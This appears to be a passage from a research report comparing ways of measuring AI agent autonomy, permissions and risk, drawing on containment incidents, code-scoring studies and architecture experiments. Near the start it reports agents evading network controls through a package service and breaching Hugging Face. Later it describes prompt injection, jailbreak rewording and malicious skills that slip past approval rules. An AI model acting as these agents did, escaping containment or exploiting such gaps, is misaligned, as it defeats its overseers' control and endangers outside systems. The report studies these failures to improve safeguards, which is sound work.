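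The testers nevertheless treat containment as something that must improve as models do. AISI now says "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models get stronger. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, its next model at the time, wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

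OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation. If each layer failed once in 1,000 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts, but this calculation wouldn't hold if there were a route around both layers. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing such shared services. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

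The owner of the sandboxed coder faces the same problem whenever a better model comes out. Switching to it would leave the coder on the same rung of the ladder, with the same tools and disposable machine. But even if the old model had made 5,000 destructive attempts without escaping, that would be little evidence that the sandbox could contain the new one, so the owner would have to test the sandbox again.

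## Measuring autonomy from code and documentation

Testing a sandbox means running an agent in it, and most of the incidents in the summer of 2026 happened during tests. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a system's orchestration code instead, on five attributes at three levels each, without running the system. This method costs little, can't cause an accident, and works on systems still in development.

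### Five attributes and their flags

Cihon and colleagues tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems in which one or more agents exchange messages and use tools. Developers choose values for AutoGen's settings, and a rater looks for those values, called flags, in the source code. One setting controls the use of Docker, which runs programs in containers partly isolated from the rest of the machine.

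| Attribute | AutoGen setting | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Conversation only: set to False | Preset tools: set to False, with a message telling the agent to execute a function | Any code: not set to False |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Constrained: Docker on, no browser settings | Protected: Docker on, with browser settings | Unconstrained: Docker off |
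| Orchestration | `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | Fixed in advance: 1 or less, or never called | Flexible but bounded: more than 1 | Unbounded: not set |
| Human-in-the-loop | `human_input_mode` | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop, or uses mixed settings | Never consults the user |
| Observability | A search for logging and display functions | Displays or explanations for users | Logs | Neither |

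Cihon and colleagues treat all five as attributes of autonomy, grouping actions and environment under "impact" and the other three under "oversight". In this report's terms, actions and environment are parts of a system's effective permissions, orchestration is closest to control-flow autonomy, and the last two attributes concern oversight autonomy. With separate scores, we can check whether a system's place on the ladder correlates with its permissions. A single total would not work for this check, because broader permissions would raise the total by definition.

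The flags are cruder than the definitions. The orchestration levels are defined by whether a developer fixed the agents' interactions in advance, but the flag is a cap on the number of rounds. An agent capped at 20 rounds gets the middle score, and the same agent without a cap gets the higher one, although the model chooses nearly every step in both cases.

The environment flag has a more serious problem. Its lower level is meant for systems with limited internet access, memory and computing power, but Cihon and colleagues note that a Docker container can reach the internet by default. A rater who relied on the flag alone could therefore give the lowest score to a system that can send data anywhere online.

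### Scoring one application

Composio is a platform where people build their own agents. Cihon and colleagues discuss its Docker setting directly, and readers can infer its other settings from its published scores.

1. Actions: the rater looks for a line that turns code execution off. Composio has none, so its agents can run any code, and it scores higher.
2. Environment: AutoGen runs code inside Docker by default, but Composio's developers consistently overrode this. Its code can change the machine it runs on, so it scores higher.
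3. Orchestration: the cap on rounds is one or less, or the code never calls the function that would need a cap. Composio scores lower.
4. Human-in-the-loop: the input mode is "never", so the agents don't wait for a person. Composio scores higher.
5. Observability: the code sets up a display for users, so Composio scores lower.

Composio has the lowest orchestration score, which would put it near the bottom of the ladder from workflow to agent. But it has the highest possible scores for actions (what its agents can do), environment (where they can do it) and human-in-the-loop (how little they consult anyone). GraphRAG_Ollama, which reasons over a collection of data, has the same orchestration score and would be on the same rung. It has a middle score for actions and lower scores for environment and human-in-the-loop, each two levels below Composio's.

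Composio is a platform whose users can build applications with several degrees of autonomy, so the scores may combine settings that no single agent has.

### How well the raters agreed

Three researchers scored ten applications and settled on a consensus. Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

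A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. The kappas in the table below are theirs. The percentages were calculated for this report, assuming that the raters' individual scores had the same distribution as the consensus scores.

| Attribute | Kappa | Chance agreement | Implied raw agreement |
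|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human-in-the-loop | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

Raters agreed most on the variable that the ladder measures and least on actions, as measured by kappa. This would help explain the appeal of ladders, since people can place a system on one fairly consistently even when they disagree about what it can do.

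The gap is smaller in raw agreement, where orchestration leads actions by about two percentage points. Eight of the ten applications share the top score for actions, so raters who gave everything the top score would agree most of the time. The low kappa still matters to anyone looking for the few systems with limited powers, because it means the raters didn't reliably pick out the same exceptions.

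The order of the top three attributes is also fragile. With ten applications and three raters, changing one rater's score for one application can move a kappa by about 0.1, which is more than the difference between the kappas for orchestration and environment.

### Testing the ladder with the published scores

Defenders of the ladder replied earlier that autonomy and permissions usually grow together, and the scores allow a small test of this claim. The ten applications form 45 pairs, and in 31 of them the two applications have different orchestration scores. For each of the 31, we can check whether the application with more orchestration autonomy also scores higher on another attribute. We calculated the counts below from the published scores, and Cihon and colleagues do not report them.

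| Attribute compared with orchestration | Same order | Opposite order | Tied | Same / opposite / tied without GraphRAG_Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 14 | 2 | 15 | 6 / 2 / 15 |
| Actions | 10 | 1 | 20 | 3 / 1 / 19 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 9 | 7 | 15 | 2 / 7 / 14 |
| Observability | 6 | 10 | 15 | 6 / 6 / 11 |

The environment scores give the defenders some support, with 14 pairs in the same order and only two in the opposite order. But GraphRAG_Ollama is in eight of the 14. Without it, eight pairs aren't tied, and all eight involve Dream Team or AutoTx, the only other applications that run in Docker. The apparent pattern therefore depends on the settings of three applications. In the 15 pairs that include none of the three, orchestration autonomy doesn't predict which application has the freer environment.

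Scores for actions show a similar pattern, with more ties. The oversight attributes do not really support the ladder. GPT-Academic, for example, has the highest scores for orchestration, actions and environment, but always consults its user.

Some of the scores are also questionable. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama as having one agent that involves a person and others that do not. Their flags would put such a mixture in the middle, but the consensus puts Dream Team at "higher" and GraphRAG_Ollama at "lower". If both were in the middle, nine pairs would have the same order on human-in-the-loop and nine the opposite order. Cihon and colleagues also write that no application scored "lower" on observability, but their table puts five at that level and none at "higher".

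Ten applications can't show how often autonomy and permissions go together. Cihon and colleagues chose five because they had the most stars (users' bookmarks) among projects that depend on AutoGen, and five because they seemed especially significant. All ten use one framework and publish their code, and the pairs aren't independent, since each application appears in several of them. The scores describe how developers configured these applications, not what harm the applications did. Composio shows that a low rung doesn't guarantee narrow permissions, but it doesn't show that low-rung systems with broad permissions are common.

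### What the code leaves out

Custom tools are the most immediate difficulty. AutoGen has a standard setting for code execution, but a developer can also write a tool that sends payments, or add another framework with its own tools. Cihon and colleagues give this as a reason actions were hard to score. A rater who looks only for AutoGen's flags would miss such a tool, and one who reads the tool's code still has to judge what it could do.

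Permissions that an owner grants at deployment may not appear in the code. Under the definitions, the triage pipeline scores lower on orchestration and middle on actions, because it uses preset tools to attach a label and post a comment. The sandboxed coder scores higher on actions because it can run any code. The pipeline's score doesn't reflect that its token can change the project's code. Its script would typically refer to the token by name, while the owner sets the token's permissions elsewhere.

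Configuration files could fill some of this gap, but few do. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites an indicative finding that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declare permission boundaries. The underlying study, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), found 6,145 of these files in only 846 of the 10,008 public repositories it examined. Even when no file declares limits, the service an agent connects to may impose them.

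Other facts emerge only when the system runs. Cihon and colleagues accept that inspecting code can't capture adaptive behavior, users' interventions, or the way an agent's actions change its surroundings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an extreme example. Someone reading their orchestration code might have learned that they could run commands and had no direct internet access, but couldn't have learned that they would find flaws in a package service and leave one another notes there.

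Even an approval step in the code doesn't prove that a person controls what the system does. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a taxonomy of six ways the software around a model can execute something other than what a person approved. Cihon and colleagues raise the separate problem of how to compare an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools with one that asks after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

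None of the five attributes covers who can write a system's input or whether the system's effects can be undone. A system that runs code for its owner and one that runs code in response to strangers' emails could get the same scores. So could a system that edits drafts and one that makes payments, if both use preset tools.

### Automated inspection

Cihon and colleagues planned to extend their method to all open-source AutoGen applications, using AI to help assign the scores. Later researchers have examined far more code than three people could read, but mostly to look for particular weaknesses rather than to assign levels of autonomy.

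*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), from the group that studied AI steps in GitHub workflows, analyzes 5,399 programs built with five frameworks. In one example, an agent searches the web and can hand its task to another agent, which sends email using a tool that always requires approval. An ordinary code analyzer follows function calls and may miss the handover because the framework carries it out. AgentFlow graphs the agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules, along with the routes by which control and data can pass between them.

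AgentFlow can't predict whether the web agent will hand over its task, because that depends on the model's output at run time, so it records every route the program allows. Wang and colleagues used the graphs to find programs in which text from a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. They flagged 238 programs, or 4.4%. In 129 of these, the tool could send something outside the system, and in 41 it could run commands or code.

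The researchers then checked samples by hand and found that 73 of 100 reports were correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow had traced a real route to a tool but misjudged the tool itself, which might only read a database or do arithmetic. Among 100 agents with powerful tools that AgentFlow had not flagged, they found nine risks it had missed, mainly because of custom tools and unusual orchestration. AgentFlow was better at tracing how an agent reaches a tool than at judging what the tool can do, a difficulty similar to the human raters'.

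A cap on rounds, used as the orchestration flag, also needs careful checking. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 repositories for agents that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their software reported 74 cases, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Some developers omit the limit, while others set one that doesn't cover the repeating loop.

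In one project, Bisheng, a loop continues as long as the model outputs another web search request. Each pass adds to the message history and sends it all back to the model. The code contains a command to break out of a loop, but it ends only a smaller loop inside the main one. A rater who searched for an exit would find this command and might wrongly conclude that the process was bounded.

The 47 projects are fewer than 1% of those searched, but that share isn't an estimate of how many agents lack limits. Hou and colleagues counted only failures visible in the structure of the code, and their software may have missed some of those.

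General-purpose security scanners do much worse on agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that established tools found only 14% to 25% of the faults in a benchmark of software that runs agents on a user's own machine. Scans can also flag too much. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes a 51-minute scan of 67 agent repositories that identified 23,866 operations that might be sensitive, an average of more than 350 per repository. Someone would still have to work out which ones matter.

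Merlin Stein, who co-wrote the AutoGen study, later classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each tool as one for perceiving, reasoning or acting, and 36% were for acting. Human validators agreed with the model 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. A single tool may be easier to judge than a whole application, which could combine several tools and frameworks.

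The validators found it harder to judge whether a tool gives an agent access to a narrow environment, such as one company's booking service, or a general one, such as a web browser. They agreed with the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3. The distinction matters a lot for permissions, because an agent with a browser can use any service that accepts it.

Stein argues that an agent's tools determine which actions it can take, while its autonomy depends on how someone configures it. A catalog of tools therefore can't show where an agent belongs on a ladder. It also doesn't show which combination of tools a particular agent has.

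### What public documents reveal

Outsiders can't inspect the code of most commercial agents, so they have to rely on what developers publish. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of this information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer systems in more depth, with 45 fields for each of 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues read documentation, websites and papers, and explored some interfaces, but didn't test how the agents behave. Of the 30 agents, 23 are entirely closed source.

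Their autonomy levels are the five user roles described earlier, from operator to observer, so they measure oversight autonomy. The levels vary by product type and sometimes within one product.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual level of autonomy | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | Takes a set of actions, then waits for the user's next message |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | Carries out a task with few chances to intervene |
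| Enterprise | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, often 3 to 5 once deployed | Runs when an event occurs, such as a new email |

The enterprise products fit poorly on a single ladder. Staufer and colleagues describe them as typically workflow builders with agents in some steps. A person designs the sequence, but once it is deployed, an email from a stranger can trigger it with no one watching. The triage pipeline also has a fixed outer sequence, little supervision and untrusted input.

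Documents can also show how products at the same level differ. Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, and HubSpot's Breeze agents can both operate at level 5. Comet works on the open web, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for it. Breeze agents mainly use a company's internal databases and tools. By default, these agents need approval to act, although automatically triggered ones can run without it.

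Information about safeguards is often missing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields that concern safety, compared with 227 of all 1,350 fields. Developers document some form of sandboxing or virtual machine for nine agents, and a way to pause or stop them for 20. Only four agents have their own system card, a document in which a developer reports safety tests. An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is absent, and the Index distinguishes "none found" from a confirmed "none". The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

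The Index contains a hint that more autonomous products have more incidents and security concerns. Browser agents have the highest autonomy levels, and researchers have documented prompt injection weaknesses in two of the five. But browser agents also read pages that anyone can write, so the Index can't separate the effect of autonomy from that of untrusted input. The eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns also include Claude Code and enterprise products from Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow.

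The Index can't be used to test the bottom of the ladder either. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and have write access to a computer. These rules exclude fixed workflows and read-only agents. A comparison across the whole ladder would need a sample that included both. It would also need a record of what each system did in use, which code and documentation can't supply.

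## Autonomy and risk in observed use and in experiments

Companies that sell access to AI models hold part of this missing record, because they can see the tool calls their models make for customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the system seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

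### Nearly a million tool calls

| What the calls in the cluster do | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Check automatically whether a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Send meeting reminders automatically | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Install bug fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
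| Retrieve patients' medical records for a user | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Move containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Customers evidently use AI both for independent work that carries little risk and for closely directed work that could cause harm. A health check that runs by itself can do little damage, but a patient's record could cause harm if it reached the wrong person, even when a human requested it. The backdoor cluster scores high on both autonomy and risk, but Anthropic suspects that many of those calls were security evaluations. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. Claude estimated all the scores, and the risk scores reflect what could go wrong rather than harm that occurred.

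Anthropic's post gives no correlation between risk and autonomy for the full set of clusters, and the ten clusters it lists don't provide a reliable estimate. Five were listed for their high risk and five for their high autonomy. Among these ten, risk falls as autonomy rises, with a correlation of about −0.5. However, this selection leaves out clusters that are low on both scores, and including them could weaken or reverse the result.

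It does include a plot of all the clusters, and few of them combine high autonomy with high risk. Developers may be keeping dangerous jobs under closer supervision, as Safin and Balta advise. Or dangerous jobs may just be rare overall, since most clusters have low risk scores. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether risky clusters are rarer at high autonomy than at low.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ladders track risk, because Anthropic uses "autonomy" loosely to mean independence from human direction and oversight. A fixed workflow that sends meeting reminders every morning would probably score high on autonomy. Anthropic also has limited visibility into the systems its customers build and can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it can't tell whether a given call came from a workflow or from an agent in a loop.

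The grading adds uncertainty. Claude produced both scores from the same context, so a call that looked sinister might have received a higher score on each. Claude also judged each call alone, so it could miss harmful combinations of harmless-looking calls. The scores therefore probably understate the risk of systems that chain many calls, which tend to be high on a ladder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) finds that systems where people approve one action at a time can also miss such combinations.

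The sample also contains far more calls from a coding agent that edits files all day than from a system that makes one payment a week, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use might not appear at all.

Anthropic reports that 80% of the calls came from systems that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share with human involvement could be lower, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It could also be higher, because some customers may review actions in their own software, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

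In the same study, people changed an agent's oversight autonomy while its place on the ladder stayed the same. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. New users turned it off in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

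Some data support the ladder's defenders, who say that freedom and weak supervision usually go together. On the public API, people were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones such as writing a compiler. Claude Code partly offset this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is more encouraging than the silence of the agents in *APIFlow-Bench*, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

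### Experiments that change the architecture

Developers choose different architectures for different jobs, so records of use can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the job. An experiment can, by giving the same model the same tasks in several architectures. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison we need. It tested 13 setups on harmful requests that involved using a browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that six of these setups completed with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

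| Setup | Who decides what comes next | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160) | Desktop (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model, after each result | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Plan first | One model writes a plan; another carries it out without feedback | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Step by step | One model directs another, one action at a time | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Fixed chain | Code sets the order of four specialist agents | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
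| Star | A coordinating model assigns work to four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Mesh | Four agents communicate directly, with no coordinator | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The plan-first and step-by-step setups differ mainly in whether a model can revise its plan after seeing a result. Their results differed by two browser tasks, three coding tasks and one desktop task, and neither setup was ahead in all three categories. In this test, at least, being able to revise the plan made almost no difference.

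The fixed chain completed more harmful tasks than any other setup in the table, in both the code and desktop tests, which is evidence against the view that a fixed order is safer. Hagag and colleagues think the order of design, code, review and test made harmful requests look like legitimate specifications to the later agents. Dividing the work can also hide its purpose, as in the star, where each specialist received only a small instruction, such as clicking a button, and had little reason to refuse it.

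The chain is not a true workflow, because every link in it is an agent. The setups also divide the tools differently, so each agent's permissions change along with the architecture. In every harmful task, the user asked for the harm, so the results mostly show whether a model recognizes a bad request. Hagag and colleagues didn't test the different problem of a stranger hiding instructions in a web page. The desktop results are especially hard to interpret, because the systems completed almost none of the ordinary desktop tasks either and may look safe only because they can't do much.

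The choice of model often mattered more than the architecture. On the browser tasks, GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful requests in any architecture, while Llama 70B completed 27% as a single agent and 42% with two specialists. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same benchmark. Moving Qwen from a single agent to a star raised its rate from 17% to 36%. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0%) and Llama 70B (27%), both running as single agents, was larger.

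A strong model doesn't guarantee protection, though. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used an automated method that repeatedly rewords harmful requests to get a model to comply. GPT-5.5 complied with 1 of 50 requests (2%) by itself and 27 (54%) inside STELLA, an agent for scientific research. STELLA adds tools, memory, instructions and orchestration code together. Switching off some of its components changed the rate much less than adding the whole system did, and the experiment didn't identify which part was responsible.

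Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered his hypotheses before collecting the data and found a much smaller effect. He asked six models questions that test for bias, false beliefs, flattery and poor judgment about what to refuse. The models answered in four setups: directly, in a tool loop, with a second model call that criticized the first, and in a map-reduce pipeline that split each question into parts and combined the answers. Across 60,112 answers, the loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and the pipeline lowered it by 7.3 points. These results don't match the ladder, which places the critic and the pipeline below the loop because their steps run in an order fixed in code.

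The pipeline's poor score is little evidence about the effect of a fixed order, however, because its splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options from the question. The experiment also barely tested looping, because the loop's code called the model again only if the model had used a tool. That happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs for which Gringras has data. In the other three-quarters, the "agent" was a single model call with some extra instructions. The agent's tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, so it had no way to do damage.

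The best experimental support for the ladder comes from *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested eight agent frameworks on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using the same research questions and 14 types of attack. They counted security breaches, such as using a forbidden tool or treating text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The average breach rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph, where developers lay out the possible steps as a graph, to 51% for AutoGPT, a self-directed agent. They conclude that structured control flow reduces exposure.

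But they did not remove any differences in tools, retries and delegation built into the frameworks, and they attribute the higher rates to broader tools and more retries as well as to weaker internal boundaries. They also loosened the settings one at a time, which raised the rate of code-execution abuse from 22% to 49% and the rate of attacks that run up the owner's bill from 58% to 81%. These increases of 27 and 23 points are at least as large as the 22-point gap between the safest and least safe frameworks, though that gap is an average over many attacks. The rate for attacks on the agent's planning changed by less than ten points, so settings alone don't fully explain the attack rates.

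Some of the figures in *Agent-Fence* also conflict. Puppala and colleagues mark all eight frameworks as breaking under direct prompt injection in at least 30% of runs, but report an average below 20% for the same attack. Their ranking of the frameworks is therefore suggestive at best.

It is easier to vary oversight without changing control flow. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested eight agents with malicious skills, which are packages of instructions that users install. With automatic approval, 89 attacks worked. When the researchers repeated these under the strictest usable approval settings, 58 failed. The settings clearly blocked 40 of those 58, and the other 18 may have failed by chance. Many of the attacks that still worked used operations the approval rules didn't cover. One agent's rules, for example, covered running commands and writing and editing files, but not reading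 them.

None of these experiments compares a sequence written by a programmer with a free loop that has the same tools and permissions. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 50% of the time against one kind of loop and 64% against another, but a model directs both. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives success rates above 60% for every type of attack on a pipeline, but no rates for a free loop in its place. The CaMeL reruns described earlier test planning in advance against hidden attacks, but CaMeL also separates its models and tracks its data, so planning alone may not explain the results.

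### An experiment that would isolate control flow

An experimenter could change only the control flow, just as Feng and colleagues imagined changing only the user's role, and then vary permissions and exposure in the same test. Bug triage would suit this test because a programmer can write the steps in advance or let an agent work them out.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Control flow | A programmer's fixed sequence; a plan the model makes before reading any reports; a free loop |
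| Permissions | A token for labels and comments only; a token that can also change the code |
| Exposure | Reports from trusted staff only; reports that include hidden attacks |

This gives 12 combinations. All of them would use the same model, tools, spending limit and disposable copy of the project, and nobody would approve actions. The model would also need equal freedom to choose arguments in all three designs. If the fixed sequence accepted only approved labels while the loop could put any text into a command, any difference in results could come from the limits on arguments rather than from the design.

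Let H(c, p, x) be the average harm per run with control flow c, permissions p and exposure x. The cost of each unauthorized side effect would include any repairs, so that a wrong label counts for far less than a leaked key. The effect of control flow is then:

effect of control flow = H(free loop, p, x) − H(fixed sequence, p, x)

The experiment would measure this effect four times, once for each combination of permissions and exposure. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) stresses that a stranger's text can redirect the next action in a free loop. If that is the main danger of a free loop, the effect should be large with hostile reports and close to zero with trusted ones.

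A developer who has to rank different systems also needs to compare a fixed sequence that has the powerful token with a free loop that has the weak one. If the fixed sequence did more harm when both read hostile reports, the ladder would put the two in the wrong order, even if the loop did more harm whenever both had the same token.

Earlier tests suggest several problems to avoid when designing experiments. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but often because the model had put off a vaguely described payment, so the researchers had to tell it not to ask for clarification. Experimenters should therefore record how much legitimate work each design completes and count failed attempts at harm separately from successful ones. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a flaw in AgentDojo where the attack text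 overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no system could finish the task. Experimenters should place attack text beside the information the task needs.

The attacks shouldn't be identical in every design. A hidden instruction to run an extra command is a reasonable attack on a loop, but it would fail against most fixed sequences, where a false value would work better. It would be fairer to give attackers equal time against each design and let them adapt. The experiment would also need several models, because the results of Hagag and colleagues varied so much from model to model.

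The experiment would be a manageable size if the harms are fairly common. It would need roughly 1,500 independent runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 5%, which is about the gap between the step-by-step and plan-first browser setups. Testing twelve combinations would take 18,000 runs per model, fewer than a third of the number of answers that Gringras scored, though runs with tools cost more. Accidents with trusted reports would probably be much rarer. If the fixed sequence had one accident in 10,000 runs and the loop had two, the experiment would need more than 200,000 runs of each to detect the difference.

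## Multi-dimensional descriptions of AI agents compared

The bug-triage experiment would need thousands of runs, which is too slow for a company that wants to launch an agent next month. As a faster alternative, some researchers and the government of Singapore propose describing each system by several properties and judging its risk from that description. Their proposals differ in which properties they include and how they combine several judgments into one decision.

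### Two papers from 2023

Later proposals build on two earlier papers. One of them, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, 2023), defines agentic systems as those that take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without their behavior having been specified in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote this definition. Its second condition is about control flow and excludes the triage pipeline, because a programmer specified every step. A regulator who used this definition to choose systems for inspection would therefore never look at the pipeline's token.

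The other is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan and colleagues (2023). According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, it shows that harm becomes both more likely and more severe as people give a system more agency. "Agency" can cover much more than choosing the next step, so this may not be the same as the ladder's claim, although it sounds similar. Later writers have divided agency up, Safin and Balta into two axes and Cihon and colleagues into five attributes.

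Describing an agent along many dimensions may still reveal little about the risk of its actions. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, including learning, goal-directed behavior and consistency over time, to compare what agents can do. Under one measure of tool use in their survey, an agent gains a point for using the best tool, loses a point for misusing a tool, and loses half a point for ignoring a better one. It would lose the same point whether the tool it misused draws charts or deletes databases.

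### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each agent a profile of four ratings, each from 0 to 5.

| Dimension | What it measures | Level 1 | Level 5 | What it helps people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without outside direction or control | One automated task, with everything else under direct oversight | All tasks, with no oversight or control | How closely to supervise the agent |
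| Efficacy | Power to affect the environment | Limited effects inside a simulation | Near-total control of a physical environment | How much risk it poses and what safety measures it needs |
| Goal complexity | How complicated a goal it can pursue | One goal, pursued directly | Goals it generates itself or works out from vague instructions | How to check that it does what people want |
| Generality | The range of tasks it can do | One task, such as a single game | Every human cognitive task | Whether rules should cover one sector or many |

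Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from the standard scale for self-driving cars. A car that needs no driver also makes its own decisions on the road, so freedom from supervision and freedom to choose the next step increase together. Software can have much of one and little of the other, but the autonomy dimension combines the two.

Goal complexity matters mainly because it makes an agent's work harder to check. People can compare an agent's summary of a document with one written by a person, but a long plan that balances several aims is harder to judge. Generality affects how far a problem might spread, since a specialized agent is unlikely to cause trouble in many sectors at once.

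The published profiles show that more autonomy does not always come with more efficacy. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 for autonomy. AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect nothing but a game, while Claude gets 3. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for both, so it has less autonomy than AlphaGo but more efficacy. Waymo's self-driving car gets 4 for both.

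Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add the four ratings together. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both limited and reliably aligned with what people want. An agent's profile can change while the underlying model stays the same, for example when a developer adds tools, so they recommend reassessing the agent for each deployment.

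### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect efficacy with risk more directly than any other dimension. They determine it from how much the agent can change in its environment and the type of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, it acts on tangible objects without human help.

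| Type of environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated by people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The numbers follow a simple rule, although the paper doesn't state it as a formula. If constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the three environments are worth 0, 1 and 2, then:

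efficacy = impact points + environment points

The rule adds the two parts, except that an agent that only observes always scores 0. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same E.3 as a robot with limited powers in a room full of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say elsewhere that fully contained agents may need only basic controls, so someone who read only the number could take far too many precautions with the first agent or too few with the second.

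The column of zeros is a problem for systems that handle secrets. The read-only email assistant described earlier could leak a password by putting it in a web address. Requesting a web page is arguably an action, so the assistant does more than observe, but the rater would have to spot the leak before choosing a column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring efficacy by "empowerment", an agent's capacity to influence what it will later sense. This measure could miss the same leak, because sending a password to a stranger may change nothing that the assistant later reads.

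The rows also have a gap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate differences in efficacy with one financial adviser that can only recommend trades and another that can execute trades worth millions of dollars by itself. The first works in a mediated environment. The second does not clearly fit any row, because its market is real, no person intervenes between its decision and the trade, and it handles no tangible objects. It could score at most E.4 as a mediated system but could reach E.5 as a physical one.

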